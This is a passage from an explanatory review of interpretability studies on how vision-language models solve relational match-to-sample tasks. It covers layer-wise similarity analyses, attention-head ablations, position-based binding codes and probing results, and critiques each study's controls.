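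For example, one sample has three blue circles (small, large, small) and the other has three red triangles (large, small, large). In both, the outer objects match in size and the middle one differs. The relational match repeats this pattern with new objects, such as green squares that are medium, large and medium. The object match reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern, for instance with one small blue circle and two large red triangles.

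In Lepori and colleagues' RMTS, each image has one correct answer, but here either choice is a defensible reading of "XXX". Instead of accuracy, the researchers therefore report how often a model picks the relational match. They ran 729 trials in both orders, so a model that always answers "Image A" scores exactly 50%.

Larger models chose the relational match more often. Among the Gemma-4 models, the rate rose from 26.3% for the smallest to 100% for the largest. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 100%, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 32.2%. Prompting GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step raised its rate to 83.4%. The perfect scores are partly due to the task being easy. GPT-5.4's rate fell to 82.5% when the samples shared only the number of objects.

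### How the grouping of images changes with depth

To follow the choice through the language model, Minegishi and colleagues took the vector at the last token of each of the four images at every layer. Within each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of these vectors, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They then correlated the six similarities with two targets, one for each way of solving the task. The table shows a single layer with invented similarities.

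| Pair of images | Similarity | Relational target | Object target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, sample 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample 1, relational match | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 2, relational match | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 1, object match | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Sample 2, object match | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Relational match, object match | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

These similarities correlate at 0.98 with the object target and −0.59 with the relational target, so this layer groups the images by their objects.

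The researchers plotted both scores for three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family from Alibaba.

| Model | Relational match chosen | Layer-by-layer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0% | object score higher at every depth |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | relational score overtakes at about 45% of the depth |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3% | relational score overtakes at about 30% of the depth |

Minegishi and colleagues interpret this as an early object circuit and a late relational circuit. They use "circuit" to mean layers and heads with a recognizable pattern of similarities and a measurable effect on the choice, not a fully worked-out mechanism.

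The two curves are not fully independent. Their targets have a correlation of −0.5, and the relational score is higher exactly when the samples are, on average, more similar to the relational match than to the object match. The crossing therefore reflects a single change in the similarities. It shows that the grouping of the images changes with depth, but not that there are two separate processes.

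The smallest model, at 0.8B, also fits the account poorly. Its vectors group the images by object at every layer, so a choice based on similarity should favor the object match and give a relational rate well below 50%. The rate is exactly 50.0%. The paper calls the 2B model the smallest Qwen3.5 without a bias toward the letter A, so the 0.8B model may answer "A" every time. Adding objects to each image gives better evidence. It raised the relational rate in models that had leaned toward the object match, and it clearly widened the gap between the two scores in five of six models.

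Another complication is that the prompt gives all four images before the instructions. These language models process their input from left to right, so the image vectors can't depend on the question. The shift toward relations must therefore come from how the model encodes a series of images in general.

The order might look different if the question came before the image. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the researchers put a task description before the image and trained linear probes to tell from an object's tokens whether the task referred to that object. The probes were at chance in the early layers and most accurate in the middle to late ones. With no prompt, or with one that only described objects, they stayed at chance at every depth. Lepori and colleagues' classifiers take no prompt, so they always process the same image the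 same way, whereas the later layers of a vision-language model encode an object differently depending on the request. Repeating the similarity analysis with the instructions before the image would show whether the crossover moves.

### Removing the relational heads

Minegishi and colleagues then tested which attention heads affect the choice in Gemma-4-26B. They ran each trial with the relational match as Image A and again with the two candidates swapped. They copied one head's output from the swapped run into the original run, at the token where the model gives its answer, and measured the change in the model's preference for "A" over "B". If that preference falls, the head was carrying the relational choice, and if it rises, the head was supporting the object match, which is Image A in the swapped run.

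Most heads had almost no effect. The strongest relational head was in layer 28 of a 30-layer model, and the strongest object head was in layer 12. In five other models from three families, the strongest relational head was always in the second half of the network.

A head so close to the output might only pass on a decision made earlier. Any head that carries the finished answer "B" would look relational in this test, because the swapped run leads to "B". The heads halfway through the smaller models are better candidates for doing the comparison.

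The researchers also set the strongest relational heads to zero and repeated 30 of the hardest trials in both orders.

| Heads removed from Gemma-4-26B | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
| Three strongest relational heads | 50.0% | 100% |

The direct answers therefore depend on these heads. But removing them lowered the relational rate only to 50%, which suggests that the model lost its ability to make either choice or always gave the same letter. If an object process and a relational process compete, removing the relational one should let the object process win and push the rate toward 0%. Removing the object heads would test the competition more directly, especially in a model that prefers the object match, such as the smallest Gemma-4. If the two processes compete, its relational rate should rise.

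The damaged model recovered completely when it reasoned step by step. Minegishi and colleagues do not establish how. Writing "small, large, small" may turn the visual relation into text that the model can compare with another line of text without using these heads.

They also removed the three relational heads while the model solved puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one. Accuracy fell more than after removing three random heads, in both Gemma-4-26B (66 puzzles) and Gemma-4-31B (80 puzzles). The researchers conclude that the relational circuit also serves other abstract reasoning. The control is weak, however, because they excluded the five strongest relational and five strongest object heads from the random draw, so the comparison shows only that influential heads matter more than ordinary ones. Removing the three strongest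 object heads instead would show whether the damage is specific to the relational heads.

### Feeding the comparison or competing with it

Minegishi and colleagues describe their two stages as similar to those of Lepori and colleagues. They list three differences: their models generate text and choose between two competing answers, they track this competition across model sizes and conditions, and they test the relational stage causally. The last difference is only partial, since Lepori and colleagues also intervened on the relation by adding "same" and "different" directions.

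A more important difference is what the early stage does. In CLIP, the color swaps indicated that the early layers supply the later ones with their input. In the vision-language models, the object process and the relational process favor different answers to the same question.

The "object" process of Minegishi and colleagues also isn't a perceptual stage in the earlier sense, because grouping images by shared objects already involves comparing them. The counterpart to CLIP's perceptual stage is the encoding of each object's color and size. Both processes need this encoding, since a model can't detect a small-large-small pattern without encoding the sizes. It may happen in the image encoder, which the similarity analysis leaves out.

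The competition may also come partly from the task, which deliberately makes the two answers conflict. A model that can recognize both familiar objects and familiar patterns will show signs of both whenever they point to different images. The discrimination task of Lepori and colleagues rules out this conflict because it defines two objects with the same shape and color as "same".

To test whether the relational process depends on earlier object codes, the researchers could edit a sample image's tokens one layer at a time, changing the size of one object so that the sample's pattern changes. If the model's choice matches the new pattern after edits in early layers but not from about the crossover onward, the language model has a two-stage order much like CLIP's. If even an edit at the first layer doesn't have this effect, the encoder may already have computed the pattern.

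### Position as a label for objects

A model that compares patterns must also keep track of which color and size belong to which object. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) attributed many failures of that year's models to this problem. They argued that these binding errors are a side effect of using separate codes for features such as color and shape. A network that reuses one code for "red" across many objects can attach the red to the wrong shape, which could not happen if it had a dedicated code for every combination, such as "red square".

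In their version of RMTS, the model sees a source pair and must choose which of two other pairs has the same relations of shape and color. The researchers put all the pairs in one image or split them across three. GPT-4v scored 91% with one image and 99% with three, which fits the binding account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% either way. Gemini Ultra 1.5 scored 56% and 60%, but it listed the features of every object correctly, so its main difficulty was probably with the relations. These models are now two years old.

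In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) examined the internals of Qwen2-VL-7B and found that it labels objects by position to solve binding. When the model is about to describe an object, the vector at the last token first encodes the object's position (most clearly in layers 19 and 20 of the language model) and then its color and shape (layers 23 to 27). This mechanism differs from the IsSameObject signal, which links the patches of one object inside the image encoder.

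Their most convincing experiment edits these labels. Each image has four objects in a two-by-two grid, and the prompt asks for the color of one of them, identified by its shape. An attention head decides which image tokens to read by matching its query against a vector from each token, called a key. The researchers averaged the difference between the keys at two positions, A and B, over many images, and used it to swap the labels:

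$$D = \mathbb{E}_x[x_B - x_A], \qquad K'_A = K_A + D, \qquad K'_B = K_B - D$$

$x_A$ and $x_B$ are the average keys of the tokens at each position in image $x$, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the keys in the image under test. Because the objects vary between images, their colors and shapes should largely cancel out of $D$, leaving the difference in position. With the swap at layers 21 to 28, a model asked about the object at A gave the color of the object at B, with an effectiveness of 93% to 99% across pairs of positions. The swap was much less effective before layer 21.

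The label therefore works whatever object it is attached to, which is good evidence for a content-independent code. But the code is for finding an object, not for judging whether two objects match. The experiment also swaps only positions that occur in ordinary images, so it doesn't show whether the heads would follow a label that no image had produced. In this respect it is closer to the color swaps in CLIP than to the test with made-up color vectors.

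Assouel and colleagues also found that when many objects in an image share colors and shapes, the position code is weaker and the model makes more mistakes. On a four-by-four grid, accuracy was 79% with distinctive objects and 59% with similar ones. For the similar objects, replacing the last token's vector at layer 18 with an average from distinctive images with the same target position raised accuracy to 70%.

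*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* traces most of this position code to the image encoder. Linear probes read the order of three objects almost perfectly from the vectors that the encoder passes to the language model. The language model adds its own position code, which plays a secondary role. The researchers tested five models from three families, whereas Assouel and colleagues tested only one. In photographs, strengthening the encoder's position signal corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers. Since information about the objects' arrangement is present before the language model's first layer, a relational stage could begin earlier than an analysis of the language model alone would suggest.

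### What the late layers hold

If the late layers of a language model specialize in relations, information about individual objects might fade there. In *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, a student project at ETH Zurich, Ravi Shankar Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained a classifier on each layer's attention maps for images of two to five simple shapes. The maps from late layers gained some relational structure, such as spatial position, but often did not show which object was which.

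This is weak evidence, because the attention maps could easily lack an object's identity while the token vectors still contained it. The arrow results show that the method can miss a lot. The model named the direction of an arrow between two shapes correctly 92.1% of the time, but the classifiers were close to chance on that question at every layer.

Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, combined probes with interventions in four models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. They made pairs of images that differ in one answer, such as the color of a marked object, and replaced all the image tokens of one with those of the other at a chosen layer. In early and middle layers, this moved the model's scores toward the new answer more often than a control replacement did. At the last layer tested, it no longer did so consistently, although probes could still read some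 of the answers there. Similarly, after layer 5 in CLIP, a pair's relation stays readable but editing it no longer reliably changes the answer. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang counted how often the scores moved in the right direction, not how often the answer changed, so their test is less strict than the swaps in CLIP.

The same study found that models did much worse when a task combined several judgments. Without step-by-step reasoning, they averaged 87% to 91% on four simple tasks: naming a marked object's color, comparing two groups of dots, judging relative position and recognizing a partly hidden shape. Another task drew on all four skills by asking which side of a scene had more red circles among partly hidden shapes. The models' accuracy on it was 58.6%, and guessing would give 50%.

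Xu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in combining the judgments, but compounded errors explain part of the drop in accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B scored 99.8%, 85.2%, 100% and 80.5% on the simple tasks. If it needed to get one judgment of each kind right and guessed otherwise, it would score about 84% on the combined task, but it scored 66.5%. However, a crowded scene requires several judgments about hidden shapes, any of which could be wrong, so perception alone could account for more of the drop. Showing the same scenes with nothing hidden would separate the two explanations.

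Reasoning raised the average on the combined task to 75.5%, although Gemma-4-12B did slightly worse with it and ran out of tokens in 42% of runs. A vision-language model can therefore spread a relational judgment over many generated words, making another pass through all its layers for each one, while the classifiers of Lepori and colleagues have to finish both stages in a single pass.
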